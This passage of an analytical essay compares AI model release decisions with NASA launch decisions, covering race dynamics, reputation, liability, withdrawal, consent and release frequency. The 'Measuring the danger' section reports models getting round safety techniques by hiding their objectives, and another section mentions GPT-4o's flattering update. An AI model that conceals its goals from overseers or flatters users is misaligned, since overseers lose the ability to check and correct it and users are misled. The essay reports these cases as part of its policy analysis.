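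In Qi's worked example, the first company to release wins 70% of the market. Competing companies release at time 0.38, in arbitrary units, when a model has reached only 32% of its possible quality. A company with no rival would wait until 2.40. The best date for society is 2.64, when quality would be 93%. About nine-tenths of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 comes from the race to be first, and the rest comes from companies ignoring the harm they cause. Other numbers would give a different split.

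Qi concludes that a minimum quality standard could get companies to release at the best time, but that a mandatory waiting period would make models worse. Qi argues that companies would finish their models sooner to start the waiting period before their rivals. This doesn't follow from Qi's equations, because a fixed wait delays both companies' income equally and so gives neither a reason to finish earlier.

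Qi also has both companies releasing at time 0.38, which cannot be right with these numbers. Each would earn about 0.15 that way, but about 0.21 if it let its rival release first and followed at time 2.40. The conclusion that the first release comes too early can still hold after this correction, with one company leading and the other following.

The assumption that better models do less harm is a more serious limitation. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor partly because it was better at breaking into computers. More development time helps with a hazard like that only if staff spend it on safeguards.

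Qi supports the theory by noting that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models within 12 days in November 2025. A race could explain that timing, but companies could also have held finished models until a rival released one, without skipping any safety work.

### Do recruits, customers and courts reward caution?

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

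A good reputation lowers c in the waiting rule because fewer customers leave during a delay, and the fear of losing that reputation raises s. In the example with r at 0, the company would wait if s were above 0.2. With r at 0.9, no value of s would make it wait, but a low enough c would.

The evidence for this effect comes mostly from Amodei, who has an interest in it being true. Some customers seem to want looser safeguards, since he has also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point for their own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in.

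Liability law gives companies another reason to be careful. Amodei wants them to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but thinks safety regulation is also necessary. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own. It probably works best for moderate harm that victims can trace to one company, and it is weakest for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company.

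### Taking a release back

NASA cannot return the rocket to the pad once the boosters ignite, but a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update and Anthropic did with Fable. A company can reasonably release such a model with less certainty than NASA needs for a launch, provided that it monitors the model closely and is willing to withdraw it.

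But withdrawing a hosted model does not undo an attack that has already happened, and a company may hesitate to switch off a product that its customers rely on. Downloadable weights are in one respect harder to take back than a rocket, because people can keep copying and altering them for years, while a Moon flight ends after about nine days. Releasing weights therefore calls for stricter criteria than releasing a hosted model.

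### Measuring the danger

The dangers of an AI model are harder to measure than wind or leaking hydrogen, and may become harder still. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

This makes it easier for AI release criteria to loosen without anyone noticing. The heat shield is a closer match to AI release decisions than the wind limit is, because engineers had to judge a hazard they could not fully measure.

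Uncertainty about h can also distort the waiting rule. Suppose a delay costs $10 million a day, and there is a 90% chance that h is $5 million a day and a 10% chance that it is $500 million. The most likely value is below the cost of delay, which favours release. But the average is $54.5 million, which favours waiting from society's point of view. A manager with a precise sales forecast and only a vague estimate of harm may plan around the most likely case and ignore the small chance of much greater harm.

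### Who agreed to the risk

Astronauts volunteer and must consent to the risk, but people whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack never agreed to that risk, and many may never have used the model.

Most of the people put at risk by an AI release have no formal way to refuse, although Amodei wrote in his September essay that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". Their position is closer to that of people living near the launch site, whom the Space Force protects, than to that of a crew. The risk NASA accepts for a crew would therefore be too lenient a standard for an AI release.

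### How soon a failure shows

The loss of Challenger was obvious at once. Some AI failures, such as GPT-4o's flattery, also become obvious quickly. But someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack may need months to prepare it, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

A month without visible problems after a release is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a safe landing. This strengthens the case for testing before release, because a company may release several more models under the same weak criterion before anyone discovers the harm. However, slow harm sometimes leaves time to intervene.

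### How often the decision comes up

NASA has launched the Space Launch System twice. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 375 AI releases, or about one per company per month. Many were presumably minor versions, but someone still had to decide that each was ready.

Frequent releases give companies more practice and more data, but they also let small risks add up. If each release independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, 375 releases would have a 31% chance of causing at least one. A company that slightly loosens a criterion each month can also move much further from its original standard in a year than NASA could between two launches.

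Frequent model releases should also make it easier for an AI company to wait. If one model doesn't meet a criterion, the company can often skip it and release the next one, whereas NASA has only one rocket ready at a time.
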